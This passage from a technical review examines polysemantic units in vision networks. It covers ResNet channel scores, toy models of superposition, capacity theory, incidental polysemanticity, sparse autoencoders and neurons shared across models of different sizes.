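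The index may also give layer4 higher scores for reasons unrelated to polysemanticity. A layer3 channel can respond to two unrelated things, such as fur and latticework, but its patches can come from dozens of classes, which keeps its class alignment low. A layer4 channel that responds to two breeds of dog can have clusters that match the classes almost perfectly. The distinctness score doesn't reliably prevent this. It measures how clearly each cluster matches a description, not how different the clusters are, so two clusters that both match "dog" best could still score well.

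Class labels aren't the whole explanation, though. The separation score uses neither labels nor text, and it also distinguished real channels from randomised ones better in layer4 than in layer3. But the score depends on CLIP, which may separate kinds of object more clearly than kinds of texture.

The scores of individual channels are unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used the top 40 patches instead of the top 50, the two channel rankings correlated at only about 0.42. When they changed the text model, the new distinctness scores correlated at 0.21 with the originals. Random errors of this kind largely cancel out over a thousand or more channels, so the difference between the stages could still be real, but a bias towards objects wouldn't cancel out.

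### Replacing patches

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters correspond to things that cause a channel to activate. They chose ten high-scoring layer4 channels, replaced the most strongly activating patch in an image and measured how the activation changed.

| Change to the image | Effect on the channel |
|---|---|
| A patch from the same cluster | rises by 0.15 of its usual range |
| A patch from the channel's other cluster | falls |
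| A patch from an unrelated channel | falls |
| A patch from the same cluster, pasted elsewhere | almost none at the original position |

In a fifth condition, altering a different part of the image also did not produce a similar rise. The experiment shows that patches from one cluster share something that the channel responds to.

The second row is hard to reconcile with a channel that responds to two things, because a patch from the other cluster is also among the channel's 50 strongest and should keep the activation high. Perhaps the surroundings interfere. A position in layer4 can receive information from the whole image, and a patch of foliage pasted into a picture of columns no longer has the surroundings that helped it activate the channel. A better test would present each patch on a plain background. The experiment also included no layer3 channels, so it doesn't support the comparison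 between stages.

### A channel with two clear objects

A layer4 channel that responded to both teapots and tractors would have a very high index, because its top patches would form two tight clusters that match two classes and two descriptions. It would also be easy in the forced-choice test. The nine strongly activating reference images would include some of each, and anyone who had seen them would choose a new picture of a tractor over one of a beach.

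A simple model shows how little such a channel would suffer. Suppose it responds equally often to $m$ unrelated objects, and that a person answers correctly if the object in the new image appears among the nine references and guesses otherwise. The expected score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^9.$$

This is 0.999 for two objects, 0.93 for five and 0.81 for ten. Zimmermann and colleagues found average scores of about 0.8, so even a typical score is compatible with a channel that responds to ten unrelated things. Real channels are messier, and the weakly activating references may help too, but a high score is not evidence that a channel has only one theme.

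The MIS is stricter because it averages the similarity over all nine references. If two pictures of the same kind of object have a similarity of 0.8 and any other pair has 0.3, a channel that responds only to teapots would have an MIS of 0.96. If half the references showed tractors instead, the MIS would drop to about 0.83. Layer4 contains the last three of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, so greater polysemanticity there would fit the drop in the MIS at the very end of networks better than the rise before it.

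### Clarity and polysemanticity in SemanticLens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* scores these properties separately. Clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of a channel's example images, measured with a model such as CLIP. For polysemanticity, an algorithm divides the images into two clusters and adds up the vectors in each. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two sums, the score is

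$$1 - \cos(v_1, v_2).$$

The table applies both formulas to three invented channels with 30 example images each, using the same similarities of 0.8 and 0.3. The last column comes from the simple model of the forced-choice test.

| Channel responds to | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Forced-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapots | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Teapots and tractors | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
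| 30 unrelated things | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The channel with no theme has low polysemanticity, because two mixed groups of unrelated images have similar averages. Low polysemanticity therefore means little without high clarity. In practice, too, one measure can improve while the other gets worse. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) calculated slightly adapted versions of both for DINOv2. One kind of sparse autoencoder reduced polysemanticity from 23% to 20% but also reduced clarity from 60% to 53%.

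The SemanticLens measures agree fairly well with human judgments, with correlations above 0.74 in user studies with more than 218 participants. The comparison between architectures covers only the layer just before the class scores. In that layer, ResNet-18, with 512 neurons, had more polysemantic ones, while ResNet-101, with 2,048, had more neurons with nearly the same meaning. This would be expected if units in a narrow layer have to represent several concepts each and a wide layer has room for duplicates. However, ResNet-101 is also much deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate width.

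Changes to training affected the scores even when the width stayed the same. A more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer neurons than the standard version, and a penalty on large activations made neurons clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. Dropout made the neurons of a VGG-13 clearer but more redundant, and had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

### A study in which the last stage was less polysemantic

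Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, found the opposite order for the last two stages of a different network, ResNet-152. They examined all 3,840 output channels of its four stages. For each channel, GPT-4o described 15 image patches with three words each, concentrating on what the patches had in common, and another language model merged words with the same meaning. Channels in the third stage had 18.3 different concepts on average, while those in the fourth had 12.7, the fewest of any stage.

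Their main measure is the entropy of these words, which is high when many different words occur about equally often. If $p_i$ is the share of word $i$ and there are $n$ words, it is

$$\frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}.$$

If a channel has fewer than 15 different words, they add dummy words that each occur once, so that a channel described by the same three words every time doesn't get the maximum score. The average entropy was also highest in the third stage and lower in the first and last. The first stage is the narrowest and the last is the widest, so width alone can't explain this pattern either.

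When people compared 300 pairs of channels, they agreed with the measure about which channel was more polysemantic 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across whole networks, the measure's score tended to rise with the number of layers.

The two studies may disagree because they measure different kinds of variety. By this formula, a channel that responds only to teapots would score about 0.70, one that responds to teapots and tractors 0.85, and one whose patches are unrelated 1.00. Gupta and Kumar's index would be highest for the channel with two objects and near chance for the one with unrelated patches. Both results could be correct if many third-stage channels respond to loosely related images and many fourth-stage channels respond to two or three distinct groups.

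The networks also differ, since the third stage has 36 blocks in ResNet-152 and six in ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues also chose patches by their relevance to the network's decisions instead of by activation alone. Running both measures on the same channels would show which difference matters. It would take little time or money, since building the descriptions for a network took nine hours and cost $70.

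### Splitting a channel

It may be possible to replace a channel that responds to two things with two channels that each respond to one. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) did this in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, where channel 1660 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The two objects activate it through largely different channels of the previous layer, so the two responses can be separated.

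Let $A$ be the input from channels that matter mainly for clocks, $B$ the input from those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and $C$ everything else. The original channel computes $A+B+C$. Hesse and colleagues replace it with one channel that computes $A+C$ and another that computes $B+C$. Adding these would count $C$ twice, so a third channel computes $C$ alone and the next step subtracts it:

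$$(A+C) + (B+C) - C = A+B+C.$$

The network's output stays exactly the same. Across all the channels Hesse and colleagues split, the new channels averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation for their own object, and their activation for the other object was slightly negative. The method needs class labels, handles two concepts at a time, and can't find a mixture of two concepts within one class. Hesse and colleagues tested only the last layer, partly because they expected its more meaningful concepts to be easier to separate.

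Bağcı and colleagues extended the idea to unlabelled images and more than two concepts. They grouped a unit's strongest activations by which inputs caused them and divided its weights among several subunits that add up to the original. To test whether extra width is enough by itself, they also divided the weights in DINOv2 at random, making eight times as many units. A measure of how similar each unit's top images are stayed at 36%. It rose to 65% when they divided the weights according to the groups.

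The result was more mixed in ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network they tested. The similarity of a unit's top images rose from 10% to 33%, but a single concept predicted a unit's activation across all images barely better than before (18.5%, up from 18.2%).

The number of meanings a channel appears to have depends heavily on how it is split. Bağcı and colleagues could produce about four, eight or sixteen times as many units from the same DINOv2 layer by changing the minimum cluster size or the number of activations they clustered. The top images were similarly coherent each time, at 63%, 65% and 67%. A channel for dogs can be split into one for terriers and one for hounds, and then into one for each breed.

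## Small models that test whether too few units force features to share them

The channel in Hesse and colleagues' study that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers might do so because its layer has too few channels to give each object its own. If so, a wider layer should separate them. This is hard to check in ResNet-50 because nobody has a list of the features it represents. Researchers have therefore trained very small networks on invented data, where they choose the features and can see which units represent each one.

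### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to squeeze $n$ features into a smaller layer of $m$ numbers and then recover them. The input $x$ has one entry per feature. Each entry is 0 with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b),$$

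where column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the layer. Training minimises the error in the recovered features,

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much feature $i$ matters.

The smallest interesting case has two features and a layer with one dimension. The network can give the features opposite directions, 1 and −1, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. The outputs are then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

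| Input | $h$ | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | (0.7, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.4) | −0.4 | (0, 0.4) | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | 0.32 |

Sharing the dimension causes no error unless both features are present. If each is present with probability $p = 1 - S$ and they are equally important, the average error is $p^2/3$. Giving the dimension to one feature and always guessing the average value of the other produces an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing is better if $p$ is below 4/7, and at $p = 0.1$ its error is about a ninth as large. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when $p$ is below 0.16.

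Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing with five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, features never shared dimensions, because the network could not filter out the interference between them.

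### From shared dimensions to shared units

The layer in this model has no ReLU, so rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change the model's output, and there is no reason to expect features to line up with single units. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the layer. They gave it five units to represent ten features, with each feature 75% as important as the one before, and varied how often the features were present.

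| How often each feature is present | Units with one feature | Units that share | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| about 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so every unit helps represent four features. The number of units is the same in every row, and only the data changes. Whether a layer has "too few" units therefore depends on how rare its features are as well as how many there are.

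Few positions in an image contain an edge, and even fewer contain a dog's head. If deeper layers represent rarer features, the theory predicts more sharing there for the same number of features per unit. That would fit Gupta and Kumar's finding that ResNet-50's last stage is more polysemantic than the one before it, despite having twice as many channels.

The table shows the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting, so a typical run might be less tidy. The task also doesn't need the layer's ReLU, and the network avoids its effect where possible. Elhage and colleagues therefore also tested a task that does need the ReLU, computing absolute values, and again found that units can share features while computing with them. But they say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

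### Capacity

A layer rarely treats all its features alike. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe how it should divide its room between them. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so once they reach that total, one feature can gain capacity only if another loses some.

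When total capacity is fixed, the best allocation depends on the marginal benefit of giving each feature more. Let $\lambda$ be the marginal benefit of extra capacity once the total is used up. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still at least $\lambda$ when it has nearly all of one. It gets nothing if its marginal benefit is below $\lambda$ even when it has no capacity. Every other feature gets part of a dimension, and these features all have marginal benefit $\lambda$.

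Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that squares its activations instead of using ReLU. If $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, its capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $k$ is the kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually absent and occasionally strong. If $k$ is 3 or less, no features share. The table applies the formula to six features with invented importances and $k = 11$, which would fit features that are present about one time in 11.

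| Importance | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Adding dimensions here lets features that used to share a dimension have their own, starting with the most important. But the wider layer also represents a feature that the narrower one left out, and that feature has to share a dimension. Even with five dimensions for six features, the two least important features share one.

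A feature with a capacity of 1 has a full dimension to itself, but it could still be spread over many units, because rotating the whole layer doesn't change the capacities. Something else, such as ReLU, is needed to line the feature up with a single unit.

### Adding units to a toy model

The effect of widening a layer depends on how many useful features it doesn't yet represent. Elhage and colleagues trained their original model, which had a layer of 30 dimensions, on 400 equally important features. They report that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the model learns, as long as there are far more features than dimensions. The number of features per dimension stays the same, so the wider layer represents more features, but they share dimensions just as much. The theory predicts less sharing only when the layer starts to run out of useful features, and we don't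 know how close the layers of a real image network are to that point.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, varied the width over a range that includes it. Their data had 512 features, about eight of which were present at a time. A fixed random mixing step compressed these into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the features with one layer of ReLU neurons. The researchers measured how much of each neuron's activation came from its strongest feature:

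$$r = \frac{\text{activation for the strongest feature}}{\text{sum of its activations for all features}}.$$

They called a neuron monosemantic if $r$ was above 0.999.

The number of monosemantic neurons rose with width throughout, but their share of the layer peaked at one neuron per feature and then fell. The researchers suspect that longer training would have raised the share in the widest models. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, for a total of 513 monosemantic neurons, about half the layer. The remaining four features had neurons that were nearly monosemantic.

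The error fell as the layer widened to 512 neurons, with little improvement after that. Doubling the layer from 512 to 1,024 neurons doubles the number of multiplications, so nearly all of the added computation goes toward making neurons clearer rather than improving performance. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by removing connections at random, but the error rose so much that ordinary layers did better with the same amount of computation.

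Changing the learning rate or the initial bias also produced clearer neurons, without the extra compute of a wider layer. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same error at different learning rates, but higher rates gave many more monosemantic neurons. Starting every neuron with a negative bias of about −1 made training reach highly monosemantic solutions much more reliably, because weak interference from other features then doesn't activate the neuron. This bias sometimes raised the error slightly in layers of 512 neurons or fewer, but lowered it in wider layers. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) similarly describes toy models in which changing weight decay changes the amount of superposition at a fixed width.

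Some polysemantic neurons remained no matter how many spare neurons the network had, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain them. In the most monosemantic networks, 65 neurons responded to a large fraction of the features, one more than the 64 numbers in the input. When the input had 32 numbers, there were 33 such neurons, and when it had 128, there were 130. Together, these neurons pass forward a rough copy of the input, which the network uses to adjust its confidence in the features it has found.

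A narrow input can also cancel the benefit of a wide layer. As Jermyn and colleagues made features more common, monosemantic neurons became rarer, and almost none remained once the average input contained twice as many features as it had dimensions. A wide layer can't cleanly separate features that were irreversibly mixed in its input. The AlexNets in which only conv5 was wider may have had this problem.

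### Features that collide by chance

Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that features can share a unit even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. At the start of training, one unit's random weights may match a feature slightly better than any other unit's do. Training strengthens that match until the unit alone represents the feature. If the same unit starts as the best match for both dogs and airplanes, it can end up representing both. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

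The expected number of such collisions is simple to work out. With $n$ features and $m$ units, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, and each pair has a chance of $1/m$ of starting on the same unit. The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

If 100 features are assigned at random to 1,000 units, the expected number of feature pairs that share a unit is 4,950/1,000, or about 5, even though there are ten units for every feature. The next table gives the expected result of assigning 100 features to units at random.

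| Units | Colliding pairs | Units with one feature | Units with several | Share of occupied units with one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | 37 | 26 | 58% |
| 200 | 24.8 | 61 | 18 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 91 | 5 | 95% |

The last column counts only units that have a feature. As a share of the whole layer, units with exactly one feature fall from 37% to 9%, because most units in the widest layer have no feature.

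Lecomte and colleagues tested the idea in a model similar to Elhage and colleagues' first model, but with a penalty on the total size of the activations. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero by the same amount, while the benefit of representing a feature strengthens large weights more than small ones. Only the largest weight for each feature remains, which concentrates the feature on one unit.

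If two features that collide on a unit push it in the same direction, they interfere, and the unit keeps only one of them. If they push it in opposite directions, the network can distinguish them by sign, as with two features in one dimension, and both can stay. About half of the collisions are harmless in this way, so roughly $n^2/4m$ shared units should remain. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units agreed well with this formula, which gives 64 shared units for the narrowest layer and four for the widest.

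Real channels may not behave the same way. The model received only one feature at a time, so two features on one unit could never interfere with each other. If features often appeared together, the error would rise and training might separate them. The harmless collisions also require a unit that can be negative, but a channel has no negative values after ReLU. However, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that other conditions, such as noise in the units, can cause incidental polysemanticity, so the idea doesn't depend on this one model.

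### What each account predicts for a wider layer

The two accounts are compatible, and a real layer could have both kinds of sharing. But they make different predictions about width.

If a shortage of units causes the sharing, widening a layer should first let it represent more features, with little change in how much each unit shares. Sharing should drop when the layer has nearly enough units for the useful features. If chance causes the sharing, there is no such turning point. The expected number of collisions is proportional to $1/m$, so doubling the width $m$ halves it, and some collisions remain even when the layer has well over one unit per feature. With 100 features, the layer would need about 5,000 units to bring the expected number below one.

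The accounts also differ on the effect of retraining the same network. If features share units by chance, each run should pair different features. Elhage and colleagues found a more predictable pattern in superposition, where features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, while features that always occur together tend to get directions at right angles. If retrained copies of a ResNet-50 kept producing channels that respond to both clocks and cauliflowers, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

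None of the width experiments in convolutional networks can distinguish between the two accounts. The extra concepts in the widened AlexNet are consistent with both, and Network Dissection gives each unit only one label, so it can't show whether features were sharing units less.

Some sharing would probably remain under either account, because it is useful. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish features that share dimensions for lack of room from features that share them because they are related. Their example of related features is the days of the week, which a network might arrange in a circle so that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday. Similarly, two units in an image network could represent the angle of an edge, with each angle a different mixture of the two. Someone who tested one of these units might call it polysemantic, but there would be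 no reason to expect a wider layer to split it.

### How wide a layer must be to read features back

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) work out how much width is needed for superposition. They study the same formula as Elhage and colleagues, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$, but with features that are either present or absent, and ask when the output identifies exactly the features that are present.

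Whether features that share units can be recovered depends mainly on how many are present at once. If a layer of width $d$ represents $n$ possible features along well-spread directions, up to about $d/\log n$ of them can be recovered when the combination is random, but only about $\sqrt{d}$ if recovery must work for every combination. The total number of features hardly matters in the random case because it affects the limit only through its logarithm.

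Here are the two limits for 10,000 features, leaving out the constant factors, which the theory doesn't fix at 1:

| Width | Random combinations | Every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 56 | 23 |
| 2,048 | 222 | 45 |

Making the layer four times as wide allows four times as many features at once in the random case but only twice as many in the worst case.

The width a layer needs also depends on how its features are read out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that for a single linear map to recover every combination of features, the width must grow almost with the square of the number of features present. A method that searches for the sparsest set of features that fits needs a width roughly proportional to that number. So a layer can contain a feature in full even when a simple classifier on top of it can't extract the feature accurately.

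These results concern the whole layer, and a single unit could be unreadable in every case. A layer that stores 10,000 features in 512 units must have polysemantic units. The theory shows how little width a network needs to work, which is one reason to doubt that training would use extra width to make units clearer.

Computing with features takes more room than storing them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, describe how a layer could do this with shared neurons. Suppose a feature should be active only when inputs $x_3$ and $x_6$ are both 1. Neurons 4 and 10 each compute

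$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_6 - 1),$$

and the feature counts as present if both are active. Either neuron can also belong to other features, as long as few features have the same combination of neurons. Small networks trained on logical formulas developed codes of this kind. When the formulas became too long for the number of neurons, there was no room for enough distinct codes and accuracy broke down. With codes like these, an added neuron can make the existing codes more distinct without being dedicated to any one feature.

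### Spare units don't always specialise

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with far more units than the task needed. Each network had a single layer of 4,096 neurons, and the data came in 25 clusters, each with its own rule for predicting a number. The researchers called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along the directions that matter for one cluster. They called a specialised neuron monosemantic if more than half of its activation energy (its average squared activation, summed over the clusters) came from that cluster.

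The researchers repeated the experiment with four activation functions (the nonlinear step after each neuron). The last column is the product of their two percentages, which gives the share of active neurons that are both specialised and monosemantic.

| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised | Monosemantic, among the specialised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
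| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

GELU is a smoother version of ReLU. In the other two, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate. "Active" neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance.

With ReLU there were about 155 active neurons per cluster, but only a tenth of the active neurons were dedicated to a single cluster. A shortage of units can't explain that. The share was about four times as high with the gated functions, although the layer width and data were the same. However, ReLU had the most neurons that were both specialised and monosemantic, about 400, compared with about 170 for ReGLU and about 100 for SwiGLU.

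Neurons still specialised far more often than chance would produce, since almost none passed the test after the weights were randomly redirected. The experiment didn't vary width, and its clusters are much better separated than categories of photographs. But the result is consistent with van Meegen and Sompolinsky's finding that the nonlinearity affects how a wide layer distributes information. The nonlinearity is therefore another possible explanation for differences between real networks such as ConvNeXt, which uses GELU, and ResNet-50, which uses ReLU.

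### Does any of this show up in trained image networks?

Researchers can test one prediction from the toy models in real networks without changing their width. Elhage and colleagues found that a model with superposition was more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to mislead it as one without it. Because overlapping features interfere with each other, an attacker can disturb an important feature through the many unimportant ones that overlap with it. Training a network to resist such changes should therefore reduce sharing and might make its units easier to interpret.

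In Zimmermann and colleagues' human study, Robust ResNet-50 scored clearly higher than the ordinary version only with synthesised images. This is weak support at best, because robust training may simply make synthesised images look more natural. In the toy models, superposition disappeared completely only when the attacks used in training were unreasonably strong.

Sparse autoencoders are a more direct test. If a layer stores features as overlapping directions, it should be possible to find those directions and give each one its own unit. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this after training, without changing the network. For a layer with activations $v$, a common version computes

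$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^T (v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}^T z + b,$$

and learns its weights by minimising

$$\|v - \hat{v}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the new units in $z$ at zero. There are usually more new units than old ones, so the autoencoder resembles a wider layer that carries the same information.

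Studies using different measures disagree on whether these new units are easier to interpret. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS to compare sparse autoencoder features with ordinary units and found no systematic gain. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reported a very large gain in a transformer-based version of CLIP. The table gives the score of the best unit in each case, for one of the two kinds of autoencoder in the study. "×4" means four times as many units as in the original layer.

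| Place in the network | Original units | ×1 | ×4 | ×16 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Layer 22 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Final output | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain comes at ×1, where the autoencoder has no more units than the original layer, so having only a few units active at a time seems to matter more than having many units. Part of the further rise with width is expected because the table shows the best unit in each layer, and 64 times as many units give 64 times as many chances of finding a very good one.

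The scoring method explains much of the contrast with the MIS. The researchers rescale each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and then average the similarity between all pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs that activate the unit strongly. If $a_i$ is the rescaled activation for image $i$ and $s_{ij}$ the similarity of images $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j}.$$

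(The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but then no unit could get close to 1.00 on a varied set of images.)

For example, two hypothetical units might respond most strongly to parrots, which appear in 1% of the images. Any two parrot images have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have 0. The first unit has an activation of 1 for parrots and 0 for everything else, so it scores 0.8. The second has an activation of 1 for parrots and about 0.5 for nearly everything else, so parrots make up only 2% of the weight and the unit scores 0.0003. The MIS would be high for both units because it uses only the images with extreme activations.

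The original units in CLIP are probably like the second one. They can be positive or negative, so a typical image lands in the middle after rescaling. Their scores of 0.01 may therefore reflect constant activity more than a lack of clear themes. Both measures are valid, since a unit that is half active for every image detects parrots poorly. But a sparse autoencoder is designed to remove that constant activity, and the MIS can hardly reflect the improvement.

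When people compared sets of strongly activating images, their choices usually agreed with the new score. Across 1,000 questions, the majority of three participants chose the set with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were close and 94% when they were far apart. This supports the score as a measure of how similar a unit's top images look, but the comparisons didn't test whether people notice how active a unit is on all other images.

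The choice of model matters too. Most of the CLIP units came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues point out that nothing in a residual stream encourages features to line up with single units. A ReLU after a convolutional layer does encourage features to line up with single channels, as the rotation tests showed, so an autoencoder has less to improve there.

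Other recent results are less one-sided. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders often gave more interpretable units. They also warn that explanations based on images above an activation cut-off can be unstable, because many of those images barely pass it, so a small change in the cut-off replaces them. Bağcı and colleagues' results for DINOv2 were mixed.

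Even a clear gain would be uncertain evidence for superposition. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. An autoencoder can apparently produce readable units without finding the directions the network uses.

The new units can also be polysemantic. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces this to features that often occur together, whether or not they are correlated. For instance, two independent features that each appear in 80% of images occur together in 64% of them. An autoencoder that has to keep few units active can represent both with one unit instead of two. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, features share units most easily when they rarely occur together. A polysemantic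 unit in an autoencoder is therefore not necessarily left over from the original layer.

A better test of width would apply the same sparse autoencoder to matched convolutional layers in a narrower and a wider network, such as ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50. If features share units because there are too few, the autoencoder should find more features in the wider network, or each feature should depend on fewer of the original channels. If the number of features and the number of channels per feature were the same in both networks, the extra channels would not have relieved the shortage.

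## Neurons that recur across vision models as the models grow

Large vision models, unlike toy models, have no known list of features, but a neuron that appears in several independently trained models probably represents something real in the images. *Rosetta Neurons* introduced the search for these shared neurons in 2023 and named them after the Rosetta Stone, which carries one text in several scripts. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted such neurons in models of increasing size. Larger models had more of them, but they made up a smaller share of all neurons.

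### Finding the same neuron in two models

Each comparison in the vision experiments includes an image generator and at least one model that analyses images. The generator makes 50,000 pictures, which the other model then processes. If the two models' activation maps differ in size, the computer resamples one to fit the other. The similarity of neurons $u$ and $v$ is the correlation between their activations over all $T$ positions in all the pictures:

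$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{a_u(t)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{a_v(t)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. Two neurons count as shared if each is the other's best match (mutual nearest neighbours). The table shows invented correlations between three neurons in model A and three in model B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
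| A1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A1 pairs with B1, and A3 pairs with B2 even though their correlation is only 0.4. A2 has no partner despite its correlation of 0.7 with B1, because B1 correlates more strongly with A1. The rule can therefore leave out an interpretable neuron that duplicates another one.

The image-analysis models came from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families, and the generators were diffusion models that produce a picture in one step. The models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. All were transformers, and the neurons came from their feedforward layers.

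To check whether generated pictures give different matches from photographs, Dravid and colleagues matched an OpenCLIP model with a DINOv2 model on both kinds of image. Generated pictures yielded about 93% as many shared neurons as photographs. Of all the shared neurons found with either kind of image, roughly 80% were found with both.

### How the number of shared neurons grows

The number of neurons a vision model shares with other models is roughly proportional to $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the model's total number of neurons and $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about 3 to 5 times as many shared ones, so the fraction that are shared falls to between a third and a half of what it was.

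Accidental matches don't explain the growth, even though larger networks offer more opportunities for them. Untrained networks of different sizes didn't reproduce the scaling law. When the group shuffled the positions in one model's activations, so that the comparison no longer lined up the same parts of the same inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number didn't increase steadily with model size.

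Larger models also tend to be trained differently. The best control for this comes from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same way. The group matched two copies of each model that started from different random weights.

| Neurons | Shared before training | Shared after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 17% |
| 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 13% |
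| 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5% |

The exponent after training is 0.68. The three smallest models all have six layers and differ in width, so the drop in the share of recurring neurons from 17% to 12% can't come from depth. This is evidence that width alone can lower the share, though it comes from language models and doesn't measure how readable the neurons are.

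The law doesn't hold for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, where the number of shared neurons didn't rise steadily with model size. The group suspects this is because DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps intermediate representations close to their state earlier in training.

### Clearer shared neurons, more mixed remaining ones

To measure selectivity, the group showed the AI model GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated a neuron, with maps of where the neuron responded. GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained all 20. At each model size, the group tested five separate sets of 100 shared neurons and five sets of 100 others.

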